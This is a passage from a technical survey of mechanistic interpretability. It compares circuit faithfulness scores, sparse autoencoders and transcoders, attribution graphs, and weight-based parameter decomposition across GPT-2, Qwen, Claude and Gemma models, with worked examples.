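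Chen and colleagues measured completeness differently from Wang and colleagues, by deleting the circuit from the model and measuring how much performance on the task fell. For the same number of edges, deleting a circuit found by the combined search reduced performance more. Repeated runs of the combined search also produced more similar circuits. Faithfulness, the usual score, was about the same as with noising alone, so a practical benefit is hard to demonstrate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This also means a circuit can omit half of every OR arrangement without lowering its faithfulness score.

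### What the sizes count

Zhang and colleagues scored four circuits for the same task, one that Wang and colleagues found by hand and three found by automated methods. The table gives F for three kinds of replacement: an average, the activation from a single counterfactual prompt, and a constant trained to disturb the output as little as possible.

| Circuit | Size | Share of GPT-2 small | F, average | F, single prompt | F, trained constant |
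|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 18% of heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.2% of edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 20% of edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 0.8% of edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The EAP-IG circuit is the smallest one the researchers tried that reached an F of 0.85 on a separate set of prompts, with single-prompt replacements. Its 6,498 edges are a fifth of the total, so they presumably tried a series of round percentages, and a somewhat smaller circuit might also have passed. But ACDC reached a similar score on the single-prompt measure with one-sixteenth as many edges, so whether the task appears to need 1% or 20% of the network depends partly on the search algorithm. However, the larger circuit reproduces more of the model's mistakes, which F does not measure.

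The share also depends on what one counts. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 18% of the heads, but each head belongs to it only at certain positions in the text, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the circuit, about 3% of all edges.

None of these figures covers the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. The MLP layers hold two-thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's 12 layers, while the 26 heads hold only about 6%. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first left performance good, but ablating all of those after the first made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP layers to future work, so their F measures how well the 26 heads perform with the help of 12 unexplained MLP layers. The automated searches do treat each MLP layer as a component they can cut, but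 an edge leading into an MLP layer indicates only that the layer matters, not what it computes.

### Why one circuit gets several scores

The hand-made circuit scores 0.956 or 0.644 depending on the replacement, although it is the same 26 heads both times. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that such scores are highly sensitive to choices that look like technical details. They list six:

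- how finely one divides the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether one replaces a component's whole output or only what passes along one edge
- the replacement value
- the positions in the text at which one intervenes
- whether one damages a normal run or repairs a counterfactual one
- whether one intervenes on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. Such a test leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those outside the circuit, so it is easier to pass than one that ablates individual edges. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation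 partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

Whether a method finds the correct circuit can depend on the values it uses to replace activations. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they already knew the correct circuits. ACDC recovered them at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with counterfactual activations. This does not make zeros the best choice in general, since Wang and colleagues found that they gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.

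The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, removes some of this freedom by fixing the prompts, the counterfactual prompts, and the split between prompts for discovery and prompts for testing. Its tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, on models of up to eight billion weights. Each search method must supply circuits of many sizes, from a fraction of a percent of the edges up to the whole model, and the benchmark measures F at each size. Two numbers summarise the resulting curve. The first is the area under it, which is large if small circuits already perform well. The second is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, which is zero only if the circuits match the model at every size. The second measure suits prediction better because it penalises circuits with an F above 1, such as the Edge Pruning circuit above,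 whose F was 1.486.

The curve shows how a circuit's agreement with the model changes with its size, rather than giving a single percentage. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's edges gave the same answer as the model on 80.3% of the harder science questions that the model got right.

### From 26 heads to 189

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the indirect object task is narrow. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) maps a more general ability in Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion weights and 1,152 attention heads. Counted the same way, it has eight times as many heads as GPT-2 small and about sixty times as many edges, roughly two million.

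Gao and Gao's prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The model then has to label a new sentence, and since it cannot have memorised what the labels mean, it has to infer this from the examples. They report that about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label that follows it. At the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads compare its class with the stored ones and copy the matching labels. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards it.

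To test the account, they kept the heads they had named and replaced each remaining head's output with the output it gave on another prompt. The margins below are differences in log-probability, on the same scale as those for GPT-2 small. The symbol labels are pairs like "foo" and "bar", and the rare labels are invented words like "zorp" and "quil".

| Heads kept | Share of all heads | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare labels |
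|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 100% | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | 0% | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 16% | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The F formula gives 0.59 for the symbol labels and 0.51 for the rare ones. They found the other 110 heads while studying ordinary-word labels, such as "animal" and "food", which many more heads can copy. They regard the circuit of all 189 heads as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads in those layers no longer hurts performance.

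But removing the leftover heads more than doubles the margin, giving an F of about 2.3 for both kinds of label. On balance, then, the unnamed heads in the later layers also reduce the margin. The circuit may well be a complete account of how the model can do the task, but it forecasts the margin less accurately than the 79-head version, since it would predict confident answers on prompts where the model is close to undecided. The match is much better on ordinary-word labels, where the part of the margin that follows the examples is 2.87 and the 189 heads come within 0.16 of it.

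The test also disrupts less of the model than it seems to. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. At every earlier position, all 1,152 heads ran normally, including those that store the examples. The MLP layers also kept running, and removing the ones outside the last few layers lowers the margin on symbol labels by 1.1, twice the model's margin on the symbol prompts in the table.

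Part of what the 79 heads miss is spread across many other heads, each with a very small effect. Gao and Gao ablated each of the 640 heads in the first 20 layers separately, and 636 of them changed the margin by no more than 0.02. But removing all the unnamed heads in those layers together lowers the margin by 0.16 on symbol labels and 0.29 on rare ones, more than a quarter of the margin in each case. A search that drops every component whose individual effect is below a threshold will discard nearly all of these heads, however carefully it measures each one.

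Many readers are also needed because no head adds more than 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 takes at least seven. In practice, when Gao and Gao switched the new sentence to the other class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the answer and 46 for 80%. To test whether a few stronger heads could do the same job, they removed 17 of the 20 main readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four. The multiplication recovered about half of the loss on rare labels and much less on symbol labels, which suggests that the removed heads added information the other three did not, as well as strength. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, so some of the 189 may be unnecessary.

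The choice of replacement values affected the results here too. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, their named heads did no better than random ones. In an early version, they took replacements from the next prompt in their file, which often contained the same sentences with different labels. Such mismatches shifted results by up to 1 in either direction, about as much as the margin itself.

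The same kinds of head appear in two other models, but in different places and numbers. The final circuit has 122 of 576 heads (21%) in SmolLM3-3B and 163 of 672 (24%) in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 16% in Qwen and 18% for the indirect object task. The tests are too different for these figures to support a rule that a task takes about a fifth of a model's heads. Gao and Gao's circuits only have to work at one position, while Wang and colleagues' circuit has to work at all of them.

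## Mapping features and measuring what they leave out

Neither Wang and colleagues' circuit nor Gao and Gao's explains the MLP layers, and single neurons are poor units for mapping them. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations in terms of features. In practice, this network never reproduces the activations perfectly, and the error is a first measure of what the map leaves out.

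### Learning features from activations

A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations at one point in a language model and tries to output the same activations. In between, it has to express them using a large set of learned features, which researchers call a dictionary. An encoder computes each feature's strength by multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights and replacing negative results with zero. A decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

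loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term, the sparsity penalty, keeps most features at zero for any one token, so a person has only a few to read, but it makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose the activations consist of a single feature with true strength a and a direction of length one. If the autoencoder gives it strength s, the loss is (a − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one of strength 0.08 becomes 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold it must exceed, and TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

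A sparse autoencoder describes activations, but not the computation that turns one set of activations into the next. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to later layers.

| Tool | What a feature reads | What it helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations at one point | the same activations |
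| Transcoder | the input of one MLP layer | the output of that layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the input of one MLP layer | the outputs of that layer and all later MLP layers |

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on two of Anthropic's models, minimising the sum of the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties across all layers. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on average at a given token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, of which 235 were active on average.

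### How much of the activations stays unexplained

The usual measure of the shortfall is

unexplained variance = average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean

It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always outputting the mean.

In 2024, as Shi and colleagues recount, Anthropic's researchers explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which left up to 35%. Larger dictionaries leave less, but the gains shrink. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted

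unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 ÷ (number of features)^0.317

By this formula, 16,384 features leave 31% unexplained and about a million leave 22%, so 64 times as many features remove only nine percentage points. The constant implies that 18.6% would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes measured.

Researchers named this leftover part "dark matter". Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error from the activations alone, with a score of 0.70 to 0.95 where 1 is perfect, so the error isn't random noise. They also found that large and small dictionaries mostly do poorly on the same tokens. Someone using such a map could therefore tell in advance where it is likely to be poor, even without knowing what is missing.

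The apparent floor has several possible causes. Some features may be too rare for the dictionary to learn, and some properties may follow a curve that no single direction matches. Part of the activations may also have no sparse structure at all. OpenAI researchers tested dictionaries on random numbers and found that doubling the dictionary reduced the error by about 3%, compared with 16% on GPT-2 small's activations. Larger dictionaries would therefore barely reduce the error from any such random component. Shi and colleagues caution that none of this proves a limit for every possible method.

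More recent dictionaries for whole models still leave out a considerable amount. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about eight billion weights. For each token, they keep the 360 strongest active features across all 36 layers, rather than an equal number from each layer.

| Model | Features in total | Active per token | Unexplained |
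|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

These figures are for the outputs of MLP layers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones. They are also averages over layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen the same number of active features, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, compared with under 4% in the last layer. Choosing the features across layers reduced the unexplained variance in those middle layers by less than two percentage points.

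Doubling the dictionary reduced Qwen's unexplained share by about 11%. If that rate continued, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features. But Zhuo and colleagues varied the dictionary's size only by a factor of four, too little to show whether Qwen's curve also levels off above zero. Larger dictionaries need a lot of computing resources, because a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of output directions for every pair of earlier and later layers.

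A map that leaves 27% of the variance unexplained does not necessarily miss 27% of the model's behaviour, because a direction can vary a lot and have little effect. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary in which 593 features represented the direction with the most variance at one point in a network, although replacing the activation along that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. A component with little variance can also have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for a concept into a small component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Swapping the small component for another concept's put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Those results come from a company's own unpublished models and nobody has yet replicated them, but they suggest that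 the unexplained part could matter much more, or much less, than its size implies.

### Tracing one answer

To find out how features produce an answer, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, record where every attention head attends, and hold these attention patterns fixed. Do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.
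2. Replace every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, then add back whatever the reconstruction missed. The missing part at each layer and token position is an error node.
3. Draw a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error node and each likely output.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each node on every later one. For a feature, this is its strength multiplied by a weight that is constant for this prompt.
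5. Prune the graph, keeping only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.

Holding attention fixed and replacing the MLP layers makes every direct effect between features linear, so a feature's total input is exactly the sum of the direct effects on it. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel paths. One combines the last digits, with features that respond to a 6 plus a 9 and then to sums ending in 5. Others approximate the sum, and together the paths favour 95.

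The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of connections. *Circuit Tracing* reports that pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes, and that the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that graphs typically start with 600 to 5,000 features, and that keeping 95% of the total influence takes 200 to 700 of them, which is still a lot for a person to read.

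### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than from error nodes. Both use the size of each input to a node, regardless of sign, as a share of the node's total input.

Take a small graph in which a word in the prompt activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B raises the score of the answer. An error node also contributes to each step:

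| Node | Explained input | Input from an error node | Total | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.8, from the word | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Feature B | 3.0, from A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| The answer's score | 4.0, from B | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

The replacement score is the share of influence that travels all the way from the prompt to the answer without starting at an error node. Here there is only one such path, so the score is the product of its shares:

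replacement = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54

The completeness score looks at each node separately and averages the explained shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer. The answer has a weight of 1, B has 0.80, and A has 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60:

completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (1 + 0.80 + 0.60) = 0.81

The same graph is 54% explained by the replacement score and 81% explained by the completeness score. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly known, whereas the replacement score falls with every step at which something is missing.

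Real graphs show a similar gap. Zhuo and colleagues report an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and completeness of 0.80, while separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, had 0.37 and 0.78. Both kinds of transcoder explain nearly the same share of each node's input. Shi and colleagues suggest that the replacement scores differ because the cross-layer graph has shorter paths, which meet fewer error nodes. A rough calculation supports this. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising each completeness score from the first example to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement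 scores.

Pruning lowers both scores because the influence of anything removed counts as unexplained. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

Neither score measures whether anyone understands the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calculates replacement scores for graphs made of ordinary neurons and notes that using all of them gives a perfect 1.0, since no error is left. That graph would be almost unreadable, so the scores are informative only alongside the number of active features. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, for example, a JumpReLU transcoder left more variance unexplained than a TopK one with the same number of active features in every layer (32% against 28%), yet had a slightly higher replacement score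 (0.589 against 0.577). They attribute the higher score to its larger number of active features, 452 against 360, which gives influence more routes through the graph.

### Running without the error nodes

With its error nodes in place, the replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on a given prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to the input. Both the errors and the fixed attention patterns have to be obtained by first running the original model on that input. An attribution graph therefore explains an answer the model has already given and can't predict the next one by itself.

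A forecast would require running the replacement model without the corrections. In the small graph above, removing the error nodes reduces feature A from 2.0 to 1.8, which lowers feature B from 4.0 to 2.7 and the answer's score from 5.0 to 2.7. If the strongest rival scores 3.5 in both models, the original model outputs the answer but the replacement model outputs the rival. If B had a threshold of 3, it would switch off and the answer's score would fall to zero.

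We can't tell from the scores whether this will happen. Suppose the last error node contributed −1.0 instead of 1.0. Both scores would stay the same, but the original model's score for the answer would be 3.0, and the rival would score higher. So a replacement score of 0.54 does not limit how far the remainder can move the margin.

When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest replacement model for the 18-layer network on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. They did not fix the attention patterns, so errors in the early layers could also change where later heads attended. They tested it on varied pieces of ordinary text, keeping only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out trivial predictions. Easier or narrower prompts give much higher figures, so a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how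 difficult the prompts are. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion weights, using 50 prompts for each stage of an agent's memory task.

The 50% figure also covers only prompts that the original model answered correctly, and Zhuo and colleagues scored their graphs only on such prompts. These results therefore don't show whether feature maps predict a model's mistakes, which is where the 26-head circuit for the indirect object task did worst.

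The graphs are less informative than their scores might suggest. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs in the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they described this as their own impression and hard to quantify. Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model refusing a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably reconstructs the prompt badly because it is unlike ordinary text. This is a serious limitation for predicting how a model responds to unusual inputs.

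### Features with misleading labels

Both scores count influence as explained whenever it passes through a feature, even if the feature's label is wrong. Addition is a good test of labels because researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many labelling errors when they relied on example texts. For example, they had labelled a feature "a sum ending in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", so they would have wrongly expected it to respond to 7 + 8. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as different kinds of refusal.

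Labels can also be too broad. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries split the contexts more finely. Knowing one such feature therefore isn't enough to predict when the model will write the word.

The sparsity penalty can produce gaps of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short". If the dictionary used both this feature and one for the word "short", each at strength 1, they would add 2 to the penalty. If the "short" feature also carries the information about the first letter, the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty rises by only 1. When researchers ablated the "short" feature, the score of the correct first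 letter dropped by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters, which confirms that the feature carried this information.

Automatic labels do not solve the problem. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, a language model wrote descriptions of features and then used those descriptions to predict when the features would be active. It scored 0.90 on a fully trained dictionary and 0.87 on one whose directions were random.

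### Explaining where heads attend

Even a graph without error nodes would not explain why attention heads attend where they do, because the method holds attention fixed. This is often the main thing one would want to know. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph shows that the answer came from the "B" next to the correct option, but not how the model picked that option.

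Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up the attention score itself. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one position to another is a product of the activations at the two positions. If features describe both sets of activations, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

attention score = sum over pairs of (strength at the current position × strength at the earlier position × the head's weight for that pair) + terms for constants and errors

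Researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most. In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to the option 1945 because of "correct answer" features on it. The method also improves on an earlier explanation of why the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph only traced the answer back to the first "Sally". Splitting up the attention scores shows that some of the heads attend to names in general, and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles.

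This kind of account is more useful for prediction, since it implies that a different aunt's name would be copied in the same way. But to track what each head carries, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt in question. Because of the softmax, a head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for the others, and the method has no automatic way to find out why the head gave those other positions little attention. Error nodes also remain, and in the question about the war they still obscure how the "correct answer" features depend on other parts of the prompt.

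### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A cross-layer transcoder can also produce a high-scoring graph that leaves out steps the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues found a likely case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Using a separate transcoder for each layer produces a graph with a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in layer 1. Much of this simplification is convenient, because many layers merely strengthen the same feature. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph misrepresents the mechanism if the original model works this way.

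Critics argued in February 2026 that the sparsity penalty rewards such omissions. Suppose a model's first MLP layer turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" and its second turns "Denmark" into "krone". An accurate dictionary needs two active features, each writing one direction. A shortcut needs only one, a "Copenhagen" feature that writes "Denmark" into the first layer's output and "krone" into the second's. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty for a feature is tanh(c × length × strength), where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 and the length covers all the feature's output directions together. With every direction of length one, and c and the strengths also equal to 1, the costs are:

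| Dictionary | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Follows both steps | 2 | 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 |
| Takes the shortcut | 1 | tanh(√2) = 0.89 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the shortcut because it uses one active latent instead of two. The same is true of a TopK design, where the shortcut leaves one more of the k places free.

The critics tested this on a small two-layer network they had built by hand, so they knew its steps. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs and checks whether exactly one of the first two and exactly one of the last two are "yes". The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the outputs for all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a feature in the second layer, so it had in effect learned a table of answers.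 On GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained transcoders for the separate layers did not show this pattern.

Zhuo and colleagues' dictionary for Qwen3-8B-Base only partly fits the argument. It uses nearly 14 active features in the third layer and fewer than one in the last, and Zhuo and colleagues agree that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. But it uses the most active features in layer 16, near the middle, where reconstruction is hardest. So the incentive does not push all the active features into the first layers.

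One reply to the critics was that a shortcut matters only if it gives wrong predictions on new inputs, so they should look for inputs where the toy network and its replacement disagree. The critics welcomed the test but answered that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different. The reply to the critics seems right for predicting the answers to ordinary prompts, since a shortcut that always agrees with the model does no harm there, but the difference in method matters once an engineer alters one of the skipped steps.

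The two kinds of transcoder can lead to quite different predictions about real language models. The critics compared them on the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B must predict "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the passage. The graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on a made-up licence. If the second account is correct, some of what the model does with the real licence should carry over to unfamiliar ones. The critics acknowledged that they could not tell which account was true, because nobody knows the actual mechanism. They proposed penalising each of a feature's output directions separately, which would remove the advantage that shortcuts have in training. Someone who had tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models replied that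 it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

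## Mapping the weights

A transcoder can produce the right outputs through different steps from those of the network it imitates. Explaining the original weights directly would avoid that problem and could also help with prediction. The weights are the same for every prompt, so a correct account of what they do, unlike an attribution graph, should hold on prompts nobody has tried.

### A network that adds on a clock

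The standard example is the small transformer that learned modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its method in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their one-layer network took two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 70 and 60 make 17. It did this with angles:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
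2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these values together, which adds the angles, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score roughly proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies.

Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but with k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.9985. Adding a second frequency, k = 14, raises the smallest gap between the correct answer and a wrong one from 0.0015 to about 0.1, because answers that nearly tie at one frequency are usually further apart at the other. The trained network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies.

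Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance improved slightly when they removed all but the five, and was no better than guessing when they removed the five. The formula covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers, although fewer than a third of them were in the training data.

This is one of the most complete maps of a trained network, but the network's behaviour is unusually easy to predict without a map, because anyone can add the two numbers or run the network on every pair. The researchers could also recognise a known formula in the weights. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, and researchers have deduced accuracy from the weights only for tiny networks (one has 432 parameters).

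### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt at a general procedure. It writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components, of which the network should need only a few on any one input. The two-neuron network for three colours shows the idea. It has six weights, one from each colour to each neuron:

| | Weights into neuron 1 (from red, green, blue) | Weights into neuron 2 (from red, green, blue) |
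|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 |
| Component for red | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Component for green | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.87, 0 |
| Component for blue | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, −0.87 |

The three components add up to the whole network. When only red is present, the green and blue components multiply zeros, so deleting them doesn't change the output. Singular value decomposition, the usual way to split a matrix, could not find these three components, because it returns at most two for a network with two neurons.

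Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It starts with a set of candidate components, each as large as the network itself, and adjusts them to reduce three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the real weights.
- The minimality loss is the change in the output when only the k components with the most estimated influence remain.
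- The simplicity loss penalises active components that spread over more directions or layers than they need.

The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose correct components they knew. For a network that stored five features in two dimensions, the method found five components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11% too short. For a harder network that computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, it found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. Deleting half of the components usually changed the output little, as long as the ones needed for the current input were kept.

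This method needs too much memory for a language model, because every component is as large as the network. It also worked only for a narrow range of k, and nobody knows the right k for a real model in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction, so two lists of numbers are enough to describe it. Small auxiliary networks are trained to predict each piece's importance on each input, from 0 to 1, so nobody has to choose k.

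During training, the method multiplies every piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength, while one with an importance of 0 may disappear. The loss has four terms: the faithfulness loss, the change in the output from this random scaling across all layers, the change from scaling one layer at a time, and a penalty on importance. The method recovered the known components in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

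### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They worried that random deletions would rarely hit on the most damaging combination, so their method, VPD, also searches for it. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures |
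|---|---|
| Worst-case deletion | Change in the output under the most damaging deletions of unimportant pieces that the search finds |
| Random deletion | Change in the output when random amounts of the unimportant pieces are missing |
| Importance | Total importance of all the pieces |
| Frequency | An extra charge for pieces that are important on many inputs |
| Leftover weights | Squared difference between the sum of the pieces and the real weights |

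The frequency term discourages one piece from doing two unrelated jobs. The penalty for each piece is its total importance multiplied by log₂(1 + total importance). If two jobs each matter on a different set of 100 tokens, the total penalty is about 1,332 when separate pieces do them and about 1,530 when one piece does both, so training tends to keep them apart.

The deletion terms require more than that the important pieces work by themselves. Suppose that two pieces add 2 and −2 to the same score. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the score, so both must count as important. The rule also excludes a lookup table with one made-up piece per training prompt, because leaving on some of the pieces for other prompts would make the output wrong. The map can still miss backups. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the output, the map can mark only one as important,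 much as ACDC keeps only one input of an OR gate.

VPD decomposed the 28 million weights inside the layers and left out the embedding. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them (2%) were important at any one position in the text. The important pieces vary from token to token, so a map of 2% of the network would not necessarily be enough. The auxiliary network that selects them takes the original model's activations as input, so one has to run the model on a prompt before finding out which pieces matter there.

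With all the pieces included, the loss on new text was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The pieces also fall short of VPD's standard. A 20-step search for damaging deletions produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original outputs, and a 320-step search produced one of 40, at which point the outputs had little in common with the original ones.

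### Six pieces or 150

The two kinds of test can give very different maps of a single answer. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of pieces that would still favour "her". They first tested each set only with everything else deleted, and then also against random and worst-case deletions. The table gives the probability of "her" for the set that each search found:

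| Pieces kept | All others deleted | Random deletions of the others | Worst-case deletions of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" by raising the scores of pronouns. But other pieces in the model favour other words, and the small map leaves out whatever normally counteracts them. Neither map predicts the actual probability of "her", 0.586, because the searches only required "her" to be likely.

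The six pieces also predict "her" on a new prompt, "The lady lost", but random deletions reduce the probability of "her" on that prompt to 0.275. A similar search on "The prince lost" found six pieces that favour "his". Those six still give "his" on the princess prompt, so the model may treat the male pronoun as the default.

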